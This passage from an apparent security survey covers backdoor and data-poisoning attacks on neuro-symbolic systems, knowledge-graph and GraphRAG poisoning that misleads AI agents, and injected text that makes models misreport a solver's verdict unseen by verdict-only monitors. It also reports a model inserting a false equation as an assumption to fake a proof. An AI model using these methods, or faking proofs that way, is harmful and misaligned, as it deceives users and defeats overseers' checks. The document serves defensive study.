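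Suppose pictures of a 1 always arrive with the clean number 3, and pictures of a 2 with the clean number 4, in equal numbers. A trigger that always makes the network read an 8 gives 24 only for the first group (8 × 3), and one that always makes it read a 6 gives 24 only for the second (6 × 4), so reachability is 0.5. But a trigger that makes the network read every 1 as an 8 and every 2 as a 6 succeeds on all inputs, because the product is always 24. In a vehicle, a camera image and a traffic light's radio message would be related in this way, because both depend on the same junction.

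Reachability also shows only how far the rules would let an attack go, not whether it will get that far. When the target was "forward" in the hybrid, BadNet reached 0.973 and WaNet only 0.585, although reachability was 1 for both. Corallo and colleagues overstate when they say that robustness depends entirely on how compatible the target is with the rules, because the trigger matters too.

Most of the protection in the arithmetic tasks came from the clean number. If the system read both numbers from images that the attacker controlled, every sum from 0 to 18 would be possible, and the rules alone would not exclude any of them. Corallo and colleagues studied only single-image tasks in one hybrid framework. They left for future work a stronger attacker who can also poison concept labels, but even that attacker couldn't make the program return an answer that its rules forbid.

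### Rules that act only during training

Systems that apply the rules only as a training penalty lack DeepProbLog's hard limit on possible answers. The available evidence on backdoors in these systems comes from four bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology, dated June 2025. The theses are small projects and not fully independent of the later paper, because Andrea Agiollo co-supervised them and co-wrote that paper.

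*Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Becerra Merodio, 2025) tested Semantic Loss on photographs of celebrities. The network had to recognize 40 attributes, such as hair colour. The BadNet attack put a white square on 10% of the training images and added the false label "mustache". Under some of the rules, a person with a mustache is male and does not have the attribute "no beard". More than 80% of the photographs have the "no beard" label, so adding "mustache" often broke the rules.

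The table shows how the result changed with the rules and the penalty weight. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on present attributes and the accuracy on absent ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Rules | Penalty weight | Balanced accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | about 77% | 98.82% |
| 48 rules that do not mention a mustache | 0.2 | about 77% | 99.47% |
| 4 rules, mainly about mustaches | 0.2 | about 77% | 99.89% |
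| 50 rules, some about mustaches | 0.2 | about 77% | 68.13% |
| 4 rules, mainly about mustaches | 2 | 73.09% | 41.91% |
| 50 rules, some about mustaches | 2 | 63.15% | 9.40% |

The 48 rules gave no protection because none of them involved the attacker's target, which agrees with the later findings on reachability. The four rules gave little protection at the lower weight, perhaps because the software didn't adjust the penalty for the number of rules. Raising the weight made the attack much less successful, but with 50 rules it also removed about half of the network's advantage over guessing. DeepProbLog blocked impossible answers without any comparable loss of accuracy.

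Becerra Merodio used one random seed, so the exact size of the reduction at the lower weight is uncertain. Across nine results with different sizes and positions of the white square, the attack's success rate against the 50 rules ranged from 68.13%, the published figure, to 78.23%.

More rules don't necessarily mean more protection. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats*, Hamar (2025) trained a network with Semantic Loss to recognize animal attributes and attacked it with WaNet. The attacker wanted the network to report an animal that has both hooves and flippers and lives in both the Arctic and the desert. With about 500 rules extracted automatically from the data, the attack still had a high success rate. Hamar then restricted rules about rare attributes and removed contradictions by hand, and the remaining 300 or so rules clearly reduced the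 attack's success.

Contradictory rules can arise when the data contain few examples. If only two animals eat insects, one big and one small, an automatic method may infer both that insect-eaters are big and that they are small. Even the checked rules became less effective as the share of poisoned images increased. Hamar gave an attack partial credit when only some attributes matched the target, so the results aren't comparable with those of Corallo and colleagues, who required an exact match.

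Logic Tensor Networks, which use degrees of truth, also proved vulnerable when the false labels fitted the rules. In *Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks*, Guranda (2025) trained one of these networks to add two handwritten digits, after putting a white square on the first digit in 10% of the examples and changing the label to the sum that would be correct if that digit were a 1. The new label was always a possible sum of two digits, so the rules could not exclude it.

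A 6-by-6-pixel square in the centre of the first image made the network read a 1 every time, while accuracy on clean sums was 95%. A 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner worked on only 12% of images. For a 6-by-6-pixel square in the corner, the thesis reports success rates between 89% and about 100%.

When both images carried the square, the success rate fell to 0%, partly because Guranda counted an attack as successful only if the network read both digits as 1. The label for two marked digits was 2, which also fits 0 + 2 and 2 + 0, so training didn't settle which digits the network should report. The usual measure is based on the final answer, and by that measure the attack with the 6 by 6 square in the centre of both images would count as a partial success, since the system still returned the attacker's sum in 45% of cases.

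On a harder task with two two-digit numbers, several corner triggers worked on every marked digit but reduced accuracy on clean inputs to 0.3%, so any basic test would have caught them. A 6 by 6 square in the centre of the two tens digits was more dangerous, with 97% success and 95% accuracy on clean inputs. Guranda used only one random seed.

An attacker who can't change labels may have a harder time. In *How Robust Is Neural-Symbolic Model Logic Tensor Networks Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, Chiru (2025) altered training images but left their labels correct. The attack had a negligible effect on addition and a success rate of about 15% on a task that asks for the remainder when one digit is divided by another. With false labels, the success rate on the remainder task rose to about 75%. For that false-label attack, the thesis reports no loss of clean accuracy in one passage and a 12%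 loss in another.

Even the 15% may overstate how well the clean-label attack worked. The attacker's target was the whole-number part of the quotient, which sometimes equals the remainder. For example, 8 divided by 3 is 2 with a remainder of 2. The two are equal for 8 of the 81 pairs of digits from 1 to 9, so a model with no backdoor would score about 10% if the test set included those pairs.

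## Protecting the rules and facts the reasoner relies on

In the backdoor experiments by Corallo and colleagues, the attacker could not change the rules. An attacker who can edit the rules, or the facts they apply to, does not need to poison training images. In most designs that keep a reasoner, the edit takes effect the next time the reasoner runs, without retraining.

### What the store contains and who can change it

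Engineers usually write the rules. An ontology defines the categories that the rules mention and how those categories relate, for example "a database is a kind of software component". A knowledge graph stores each fact as a named relation between two entities. For example, "Stuxnet uses DLL injection" records that the Stuxnet malware runs its code inside other programs.

Hybrid systems use rules and facts in several ways. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* describes knowledge graphs that guide a network's training and ontologies that constrain its output. Other systems query a knowledge graph each time a user asks a question.

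Few people should be able to edit the rules, but stores of facts are often far more open. Anyone can add to the public graph Wikidata, although Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *RAG Safety* that such graphs often require extra permissions to change or delete existing entries. Xi, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* that security teams have to take in new threat reports from open sources quickly. Medical graphs rely more on curated sources, but they also increasingly draw on third-party data.

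Access can also be too broad inside a company. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, examined a graph of a company's source code that AI agents consulted through software tools. Those tools shared one database login, so any authenticated session could write to the graph. They also judged from public documentation that attackers could contribute harmful rules or queries to Semgrep and CodeQL, two tools that scan code for flaws, but they did not attack either one.

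### Four kinds of change

Suppose a program decides which parts of a company's software must go offline:

1. A component is unsafe if it has a known flaw, unless a filter protects it.
2. A component is unsafe if it uses an unsafe component.
3. An unsafe component must go offline.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| False fact | The store lists a filter that protects the parser, but no such filter exists. |
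| Changed rule | Rule 3 now gives an unsafe component a year to go offline. |
| Removed exception | Rule 1 loses its last clause, so protected components go offline too. |
| Changed symbol definition | "Known flaw" now covers only flaws that criminals have already used. |

A false fact affects only the conclusions that depend on it, whereas the other changes can affect every component, including ones added later. A changed definition is especially hard to notice because the text of the rules stays the same.

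### Counting what one false link changes

Suppose the parser has a known flaw. Billing uses the parser, and both payroll and the customer portal use billing. The website uses none of them. From these facts, the program concludes that four components are unsafe and that the same four must go offline, which makes eight conclusions. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds one false link.

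| False link added | Unsafe components | Conclusions changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | parser, billing, payroll, portal | – |
| A filter protects the parser | none | 8 |
| A filter protects payroll | parser, billing, payroll, portal | 0 |
| The website uses the parser | parser, billing, payroll, portal, website | 2 |

The false filter on the parser keeps four unsafe components online. The same link on payroll changes nothing, because payroll is unsafe only through billing. The false link from the website takes a safe component offline, which may be all an attacker wants.

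### False facts in a system that answers logical queries

Xi and colleagues attacked systems that use a knowledge graph to answer questions such as how to stop the malware that targets a certain program and launches a certain attack. The systems turn each question into a logical formula of conditions the answer must meet. Because real graphs have missing links, the systems match these conditions approximately. Learned functions map the query and every entity to points in a numerical space, and the entities nearest the query are the answers.

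The attacker knew the general type of model and 70% of the facts in a security graph, or 50% in a medical one. The attacker added false facts to try to force a chosen answer to every query that contained a trigger, such as a reference to Google Chrome. The table shows how often the chosen answer appeared among the top five, and how much the system's top-five accuracy fell on other queries.

| Query asks for | Before the attack | After the attack | Loss on other queries |
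|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | 5% | 55% | 1 point |
| Fix for a vulnerability | 4% | 59% | 2 points |
| Diagnosis | 2% | 37% | 0 points |
| Treatment | 10% | 86% | 1 point |

A place in the top five is a lenient standard for success. The paper's headline rate of 97% for treatments also comes from a stronger attack, which combines false facts with misleading evidence added to the user's query. That attack came close to the best results with 50 to 100 false facts, and 100 is roughly 0.01% of the about 996,000 facts in the security graph. Queries with more separate conditions were harder to attack.

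### Publishing a document as a way to write a fact

An attacker could always give a purely symbolic system false facts, but only by getting a person or a data feed to enter them. Many newer systems build the graph automatically. In GraphRAG, a Microsoft design, this takes four steps:

1. Software splits a collection of documents into passages.
2. A language model extracts entities and links from each passage.
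3. Software merges the links into one graph and groups closely connected entities, and the model summarizes each group.
4. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves relevant links and summaries, from which a model writes the answer.

If the collection includes web pages, anyone who can publish a page may be able to write to the graph without a database account.

Extraction filters out some false statements. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an older attack that plants a false answer for each question. The attack worked less well on GraphRAG than on plain retrieval, which passes matching text straight to the model. The extracting model sometimes left out the false statement, and GraphRAG's search favoured well-connected entities over newly invented ones.

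Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that targets links shared by several questions. Both "How do I detect Stuxnet?" and "How do I stop Stuxnet?" depend on which method the malware uses, so one false link about the method can make both answers wrong. The attacker could only add text to the collection and could not see the graph.

| Questions | Older attack, plain retrieval | Older attack, GraphRAG | New attack, GraphRAG | Questions affected per false link |
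|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% | 3.4 |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% | 3.4 |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 3.2 |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% | 2.3 |

These success rates count every wrong answer to a targeted question, including any the system would have got wrong without an attack. The attack did not change the answers to a random sample of other questions, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal it.

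In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which the attacker publishes text with an invented history that leads from a true fact to a false one. To exclude ordinary errors, they also measured success on only the questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. On average, the attack succeeded on 63.1% of these questions when GraphRAG searched individual links and 27.1% when it searched group summaries, compared with 77.7% for plain retrieval. Rewording the user's question, telling the model to ignore planted instructions and scanning for suspicious text each lowered the overall success rate by less than one percentage point.

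An attacker may only need to change a few existing words. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, changed 48 of the 94,496 words in a collection, about 0.05%, and report a 93.1% success rate at forcing chosen answers. They say their attacker can't see the finished graph, yet the method selects passages by analysing the graph's structure. Chen and colleagues left this method out of their own comparison because it needs full access to the database.

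In a separate attack, Wen and colleagues changed 60 of 134,072 words and reduced accuracy from 95% to 50%. The edits made references vaguer, for instance by replacing a pronoun with a general phrase, so the extracting model no longer recognized that two passages were about the same person. The altered sentences kept their meaning when read alone, so a fact-checker might find nothing false in them, but a routine test would clearly show the loss of accuracy.

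### Writing to the graph directly

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues wrote directly to the company's code graph instead of the documents. Five of their attacks together added 19 entities to a graph of about 42 million, an increase of 0.000045%. One of these attacks added three linked functions, including an input filter that did not exist. Before the change, an agent reported that it could not confirm any filtering. Afterwards, it reported that the filter appeared to prevent the attack it was assessing.

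They then gave the same false data to nine language models through a query tool and asked whether the software was protected. The models accepted the false claim in all 269 completed trials. That count includes six of one model's 30 answers, which the raters had first classed as mixed. Repeating the test with a live database gave consistent results.

How often the models accepted the claim depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked to analyse the software's security in general, three of the models accepted it in 3.3%, 6.9% and 55.2% of trials. Quality also affected acceptance. No model accepted a filter with a suspicious name, but models accepted one with a reasonable name and some wrong details in 15% to 32% of trials. When the false entries recommended plainly insecure code, the models followed them in at most 20% of trials.

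Giving the tools read-only access stops agents' sessions from changing the graph, whichever model the agents use. It does not stop false facts from entering through the import software.

### How far the results apply to formal rules

None of these experiments tested a program like the one that takes components offline. The systems that Xi and colleagues attacked use logical queries but answer them approximately. The code graph gives exact results, but a language model then draws its own conclusion from them. GraphRAG retrieves descriptions and summaries without applying formal rules, so it probably falls outside Mättas and colleagues' narrower definition of a hybrid system.

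An attacker can reach a rule-based system's fact store by the same routes if the system extracts its facts from web pages or shares a database login. The success rates don't transfer to such a system, however, and could be too low or too high. A formal reasoner applies its rules to every matching fact, so a false link doesn't need supporting links to raise its rank. The reasoner also lacks the general knowledge that might cast doubt on a fact. Zhao and colleagues found that systems retrieved at least one false link for more than 90% of the attacked questions, but language models sometimes disregarded these links because of what they already knew.

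A rule applies only to facts that use its exact terms. If the extracting model records that a filter "guards" the parser, a rule about "protects" won't apply to that fact. An attacker who doesn't know the rules' vocabulary may fail for this reason alone.

### Provenance for each fact

Provenance is a record of where a fact came from, who or what entered it, and when. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a signed record that ties each entry to the import or code change that produced it, so a direct edit would lack a valid signature. They also argue that just showing which entries came from an interactive session would have exposed all five attacks that added entities.

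A signature identifies the process that wrote a fact but doesn't show that the fact is true. If the import software extracts a false link from a web page, it will sign that link like any other. The record still lets an engineer find the page and everything else taken from it. The record helps less against small edits to a trusted source, because it will correctly name that source.

Checking a claim against a second source can expose a falsehood that a signature check misses. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues let agents search the source code as well as the graph, the search showed that the filter did not exist. Acceptance of the false claim fell from 100% to zero for two models and to 25% for a third, in at most ten valid trials per model. In a different test, the second source was a set of work records that didn't mention the filter, and the agent explained away the omission. The second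 source has to be one that the attacker can't also change and in which a missing entry is evidence against the claim.

### Signed rule changes

Rules change less often than facts, so people can review every change. The reasoner should load rules only after the required reviewers, such as two engineers, have signed them. The signatures also need to cover exceptions and symbol definitions, or an attacker could change the meaning of "known flaw" without changing the signed rules. If software translates policy documents into rules, the reviewers should sign the translated rules.

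Companies often already have suitable procedures for protecting rules. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues note that the code graph accepted changes without review, whereas changes to the source code go through review and automated checks and leave a record of their author. Keeping the rules with the source code would give them the same protection. Reviewers can still approve a bad rule, so they should also see which conclusions a proposed rule changes on a fixed set of test cases. None of these studies measured how well signing protects rules.

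### Why a consistency check misses most false facts

A consistency check rejects a new fact $f$ only if the rules $\mathcal{K}$ and the stored facts $F$ prove that it is false:

$$\mathcal{K} \cup F \models \neg f$$

The program assumed, without proof, that the parser has no filter because the store didn't list one. A check can't treat that assumption as proof, because it would then have to reject every new fact. It therefore accepts "A filter protects the parser", even though this new fact reverses eight conclusions.

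Stricter rules about which categories of entity a relation can connect help only a little. They would reject links between mismatched categories, but the attacker in Xi and colleagues' study couldn't add those anyway. It could add a link only where the graph already had similar links between entities of the same categories. Zhao and colleagues used only existing entities and relations. In their example, a false link between "Manchester" and "England" makes a system answer that the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in the United Kingdom. A reviewer might approve the link because England does have a Manchester, but the film is set in Massachusetts.

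A rule that Stuxnet uses only one method would expose a false second method, unless the false text presents it as an update. The attacks by Liang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues give the false fact a later date than the true one, so the two don't contradict each other. Showing a model the old value alongside the new one has the same weakness. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues falsified the properties of an existing function and showed three models the old and new versions, the models accepted the change in 96.6% to 100% of trials, although the same comparison did expose newly created entities.

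Deleting a fact can't create a contradiction in ordinary logic either. The check can detect a deletion only if a rule requires certain entries to exist, such as an owner for every component.

Another defence removes facts that fit poorly with their neighbours, whether or not they contradict anything. Xi and colleagues found that this weakened their attack but also made the system less accurate. When they removed the worst-fitting 10% of the security graph, the share of ordinary vulnerability queries with a correct answer in the top five fell from 100% to 93%. Removing 30% lowered it to 72%. Even the 10% filter deletes almost 100,000 facts to remove perhaps a hundred false ones.

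### Reviewing the facts that matter most

People can't check every fact in a large graph, but software can help them choose which ones to check. Before accepting a change, the software can run the program with and without that change and count the conclusions that differ. In the example, the false filter on the parser changes eight conclusions and would go to a reviewer. The software can rank facts already in the store the same way. Deleting "billing uses the parser" would change six conclusions, and deleting "payroll uses billing" would change two.

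An attacker can also work out which relations many questions share. Liang and colleagues chose their false links by repeatedly picking the relation shared by the most remaining target questions. A defender who knows which questions matter can therefore find many of the relations likely to be attacked before an attacker does.

However, the score reflects only the current facts. A false filter on the website scores 0 today because the website has no known flaw. If someone records a flaw next month, the program will still treat the website as safe. The software should recalculate the scores whenever related facts change. A threshold can also miss many small edits that each do little harm, like the 60 changed words that halved a system's accuracy.

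### Rolling back a false fact

Once engineers find a false fact, they can restore an earlier copy of the store, but this also discards every legitimate change made since that copy. If the store records where each entry came from, they can instead remove only the entries from the bad source. Either way, they have to run the program again, because the conclusions drawn from the false fact may be stored separately. In GraphRAG, these conclusions include the group summaries.

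If the false fact came from a document, the document has to be removed too, or the next rebuild of the graph will extract it again. Systems that train on the graph, like those Xi and colleagues attacked, also need retraining, because the false fact has affected the learned positions of the entities around it.

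## Checking the translation from language into formal statements

A system with carefully reviewed rules can still give a wrong answer if it mistranslates the question. When a language model translates requests for a solver or planner, anyone who can influence a request's wording can influence what the solver or planner receives. Some systems also use a model to write the rules from a policy document, so anyone who can edit that document can influence the rules.

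### From a request to a formal statement and back

Logic-LM, the 2023 system for logic puzzles, translates a problem, solves it and then turns the solver's result back into words.

LLM+P, also from 2023, does the same for planning. An engineer supplies a file of possible actions, and the language model specifies the objects, the starting situation and the goal. The planner then finds a plan, which the model describes in ordinary language.

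Because the engineer fixes the robot's actions in advance, a misleading request can't add a new one, but it can still change the goal. Suppose someone asks a robot to clear a table without moving the vase. If the model leaves the vase out of the goal, the planner may return a plan that is correct for that goal but carries the vase to the kitchen.

Later systems mostly keep this pattern. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) describes a version in which an example in the prompt shows the model how to translate, and the system either rewords the solver's output or returns it directly. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, call the three steps formalization, decision and narration. A solver can support its decision with a certificate, such as a proof, that other software can check, but the certificate does not cover formalization or narration.

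The solver's result answers the user's question only if the translation kept everything that matters to the answer. The solver can't check this, because it receives only the formal version.

### A valid proof of the wrong refund decision

An airline's refund policy shows how a dropped exception can do harm. The example comes from *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Amazon's paper by An, Bayless and colleagues on a commercial service that checks chatbot answers. The policy begins with the general rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Exceptions come later in the document, including one for passengers the airline denied boarding.

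The automatic translation produced two separate rules:

1. If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, no refund is due.
2. If the airline denied the passenger boarding, a refund is due.

A passenger who was at the gate but could not board meets the conditions of both rules. When a chatbot told such a passenger that a refund was due, the service reported the situation as impossible and returned the two conflicting rules, which a person could correct.

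Suppose the translation had omitted the second rule. The flight operated and the passenger did not travel, so "no refund" follows in one step. The proof is valid, but the passenger is owed a refund. The table compares the three possible translations. The paper reports only the "refund" answer in the second row, and the other results follow from the rules.

| Treatment of the exception | Verdict on "refund" | Verdict on "no refund" |
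|---|---|---|
| It limits the general rule | valid | invalid |
| It conflicts with the general rule | impossible | impossible |
| It is missing | invalid | **valid** |

A consistency check flags the half-correct translation but misses the one that omits the exception, just as it misses a deleted fact. If no other rule mentions denied boarding, the program may have no symbol for it, in which case the translation of the passenger's question will omit it too.

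### How Amazon's checks work

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to language models through its Bedrock service. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS announced the general release of these checks and promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a customer's rules.

AWS's documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes how a customer uploads a policy document, from which the service extracts rules and a list of variables with descriptions. A report scores how accurately the rules represent the document and links each rule to the passage it came from. After testing, the customer saves a version that nobody can edit and attaches it to a chatbot.

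When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises, such as "the flight operated", and claims, such as "a refund is due". A solver then checks the claims against the premises and the rules. An answer is valid if its claims follow from these and invalid if they contradict them. If the claims could be either true or false, the service shows an example of each case. The service only reports these findings, so the customer's own software has to decide whether to block the answer.

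Because long documents are hard to translate at once, the service An and colleagues describe also splits a policy into passages, translates each one and merges variables whose descriptions are similar. Merging could introduce new errors if two legally different conditions have similar descriptions. For each answer, three language models write separate translations and a solver compares them. By default, all three must agree before the service gives a verdict on the answer.

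The solver can catch errors that a language model misses. In one example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly says no. The usual discount brings the price to $35.75 with tax, but the park also sells $15 of credit for $9. Using the credit lowers the total to about $35.34, even though it reduces the discount. The solver found this case, while two of Anthropic's Claude models approved the chatbot's answer. If the translation had omitted the credit rules, the solver would have approved the answer too.

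AWS similarly warns that a "valid" verdict covers only the parts of an answer that the policy's variables can express. For example, a student's claim that a fake doctor's note allows late homework might be judged valid if no variable records whether a note is genuine.

### What 99% soundness means

The documentation gives no accuracy figure and cautions that accuracy depends on the translation. An and colleagues claim a soundness of more than 99%. They define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions in which the service wrongly approves an answer:

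$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

A checker that approved nothing would therefore score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining, so they also report the share of good answers that the service approves.

Researchers tested 563 answers to questions about policy documents three times each, using rules that nobody had reviewed. In the table, a "bad" answer is any that the checker should not approve, including one that leaves out a necessary condition. The LINC system also translates language into logic.

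| Method | Soundness | Good answers approved | Bad answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations that must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Amazon, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Three unanimous language models, no solver | 98.2% | 32.4% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 18.6% | 5.9% | 13.6% |

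Requiring translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. Soundness was then 99.4%, but about one in 18 of the remaining approvals was still wrong. With a single translation, the service did about as well as three language models voting without a solver, so the solver gave no clear advantage on this benchmark until the service also required agreement.

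For a security assessment, the share of bad answers approved is a better starting point than soundness, because an attacker has no reason to submit good answers. The 1.8% is an average over errors that An and colleagues generated mechanically, for instance by deleting a condition or reversing a claim. An attacker who searched for wording that the translators handle badly might get a much larger share of bad answers approved.

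### Errors without an attacker

Many translation errors leave the solver's verdict unchanged. If a model writes "greater than" as "less than", for example, both versions may have a solution, in which case the solver reports the same verdict for each. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared 950 translations of 197 problems with reference versions. In 260 cases, the translation gave the right verdict but differed in meaning from the reference. This is not a general error rate, because the sample excluded translations that failed to run, but it shows that a correct verdict on one problem is weak evidence of a correct translation.

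Language models also tend to repair false statements as they translate them. *FaithformBench* (2026) gave models mathematical steps that contained deliberate errors. One false step was $3^{x+2} = 51$, given $3^x = 5$ (the correct value is 45). Claude Opus 4.7 added the false equation as an assumption and then used it to "prove" the step. Another model ignored a false value and wrote a theorem with the correct arithmetic. Both results were valid theorems, but neither tested the original step.

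In a system that checks a chatbot's answers, if the translator silently corrects a mistake, the solver approves a claim that the chatbot never made, and the user still receives the mistake. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) found a related weakness in translating descriptions of what a program should do. Its method succeeded in 89.7% of cases on the main dataset with GPT-oss and 75.7% with Qwen2.5-Coder, but did worse when the descriptions were misleading or wrong. The models seemed to favour statements that looked valid.

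Ordinary rewording can also change the result. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, translate mathematical statements into the language of Lean, a proof assistant. They made small changes to the statements, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever". They tested all seven models on 185 undergraduate theorems and also tested the four general-purpose models on 244 olympiad problems.

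Feng and colleagues report that the two wordings produced equivalent translations in only 19% to 56% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. These rates can't be right as defined, because a translation that Lean rejects counts as not equivalent. For the four general-purpose models, Lean accepted both translations in at most 20.6% of pairs, so their equivalence rates could not exceed that. When Lean did accept both translations, they were usually almost identical, so rewording mostly caused visible failures rather than hidden changes of meaning. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025), which tested two models, found that rewording affected both validity and meaning.

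A visible translation failure can still help an attacker if the system then lets the language model answer alone. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used this fallback on a set of medical calculations. With the model DeepSeek, the fallback raised the share of questions answered correctly from 63.5% to 90.4%, so designers have a good reason to include one. But an attacker who words a question so that it can't be translated would remove the solver's protection without having to fool the solver.

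### Hostile text

AWS states that its Automated Reasoning checks do not protect against prompt injection, the use of instructions hidden in text that a language model processes. The checks run on whatever text they receive, even if someone has manipulated it, and AWS recommends adding its separate content filters.

Those filters may not be enough here. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as attempts to get around a model's safety measures, override its instructions or extract confidential information. A question can lead the translator to drop a condition without doing any of these things, and it could look ordinary, if slightly awkward.

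Huang and Deng tested how hostile text affects the last step, where a model puts the solver's verdict into words. They generated small logic problems, had a solver decide them and checked each verdict independently. They then placed misleading text either inside the formula or in a note beside it. The table shows how often each model told the user the opposite of the verified result, with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned it about untrusted text. Each model had 96 trials per prompt, and the last row combines all five models.

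| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with warning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 28% | 1% |
| All five | 61% | 14% |

Without hostile text, the models almost never made this mistake. In 57% of the successful attacks with the ordinary prompt, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. A monitor that compared only the verdicts would have missed these cases. Huang and Deng also wrote two attacks specifically to counter the warning, and the success rate rose from 14% to 22% with one and 43% with the other.

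All five models are small, and the results may not apply to the strongest current ones. For yes-or-no questions, a simple fix that works with any model is to have ordinary software, rather than a language model, print the conclusion that follows from the verdict.

That fix doesn't help when the translation is wrong. Huang and Deng assumed that the formula was correct, and there seem to be no published tests of hostile text aimed at the translation step, for either planning or logic. The 61% figure doesn't transfer to that step. A translator has to produce text that the solver accepts, which may stop some attacks. But an attacker who targets the translation can change the question the solver answers, and checking the verdict would not reveal the change.

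One defense is to limit what the translator may write. Li and colleagues' design lets the model supply only basic facts, such as "the contract has a confidentiality clause", and not statements that the rules are supposed to derive. Whatever the input tells it to do, the translator can't insert the desired conclusion as a premise, the way Claude Opus 4.7 did with the false equation, though it can still supply a false basic fact.

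### Comparing several translations

A solver can compare two translations more strictly than a person reading them. Translations $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ mean the same if neither of these statements can be true:

$$\varphi_1 \wedge \neg\varphi_2 \qquad\qquad \varphi_2 \wedge \neg\varphi_1$$

If two translations of the same text are not equivalent, the solver returns a case in which they differ, which a person can use to choose between them. *SymDiag* (2026) applies a looser version of this check to each step of a model's reasoning and flags any step whose two encodings differ too much.

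Agreement between translators is much weaker evidence that a translation is right than disagreement is that something is wrong. Suppose each of three translators misreads 10% of requests. If their errors are independent, all three misread only 0.1% of requests. But if they share a misreading that affects 8% of requests, they will agree on a wrong translation at least 8% of the time, and adding more translators with the same weakness won't lower that rate. An attacker would look for requests that trigger the shared misreading. Using models from different developers may reduce the overlap, but models trained on similar text can still misread a request in the same way.

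Li and colleagues had the same model extract facts from contracts twice and kept only the answers on which both attempts agreed. With DeepSeek, 252 of the answers kept were wrong. Rechecking the extracted facts against the contract removed 63 of these, along with 51 correct answers. With another model, Seed, rechecking removed only 8 of 128 wrong answers, along with 14 correct ones. A language model did the rechecking, so it could repeat the original misreading.

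Picking the most popular translation is also unsafe when a policy is ambiguous. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". A strict translation requires certificates from both computers and a signed token, a looser one requires only the certificates, and the loosest accepts any valid credentials. If a company enforces the rule, a translation that is too strict will block some legitimate requests, but one that is too loose will let violations through.

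The method uses a solver to order candidate versions of the rule from strict to loose. At each step to a looser version, a language model judges whether the additional requests that version would admit still satisfy the policy. The rule can become too loose only if the model wrongly approves a step, since a wrong objection leaves the rule stricter than necessary.

Experts judged the results for 20 of AWS's security policies. Majority voting chose an unsafe translation in 25% of cases, and a method that selects the most consistent answer did so in 10%. The new method made no unsafe choices. It made at least three in a further 152 cases, and possibly more, because Acar and Goldweber inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged. The method also relies on the model to assess the policy text, so an attacker who can influence that text might influence the assessment.

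### Back-translation, human review and known answers

Translating the formal version back into ordinary language (back-translation) lets people without training in logic inspect it. Back-translation performed poorly as an automatic check in tests by Singh and colleagues, who scored each check by how often it ranked a correct translation above a wrong one. It scored 0.578, while guessing would score 0.5. On a different set of translations, a vote among five attempts scored 0.863 and a language model trained to recognize wrong translations scored 0.961. The solver's verdict scored 0.5 on that set because every wrong translation in it gave the right verdict.

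The trained model is the best of these checks, but it also takes the untrusted request as input, so an assessor should list it as an entry point.

Amazon's service uses fixed templates rather than a language model to turn rules into English for reviewers, which avoids introducing new errors at that stage. Omissions are still hard to notice. If the translation has lost the denied-boarding exception, the reviewer reads that a passenger who did not travel on a flight that operated gets no refund, which matches the opening of the policy almost word for word. Reviewers are more likely to find the omission if they start from the policy and look for a rule matching each sentence.

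For the airline policy, review reduced wrong approvals on 62 test questions from two to none and raised the share of good answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. The review took several hours of work, and An and colleagues used some of the same questions while doing it. Only 18 of the 62 answers were bad, so the true approval rate for bad answers could still be as high as about 15%. Larger policies are harder to review. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

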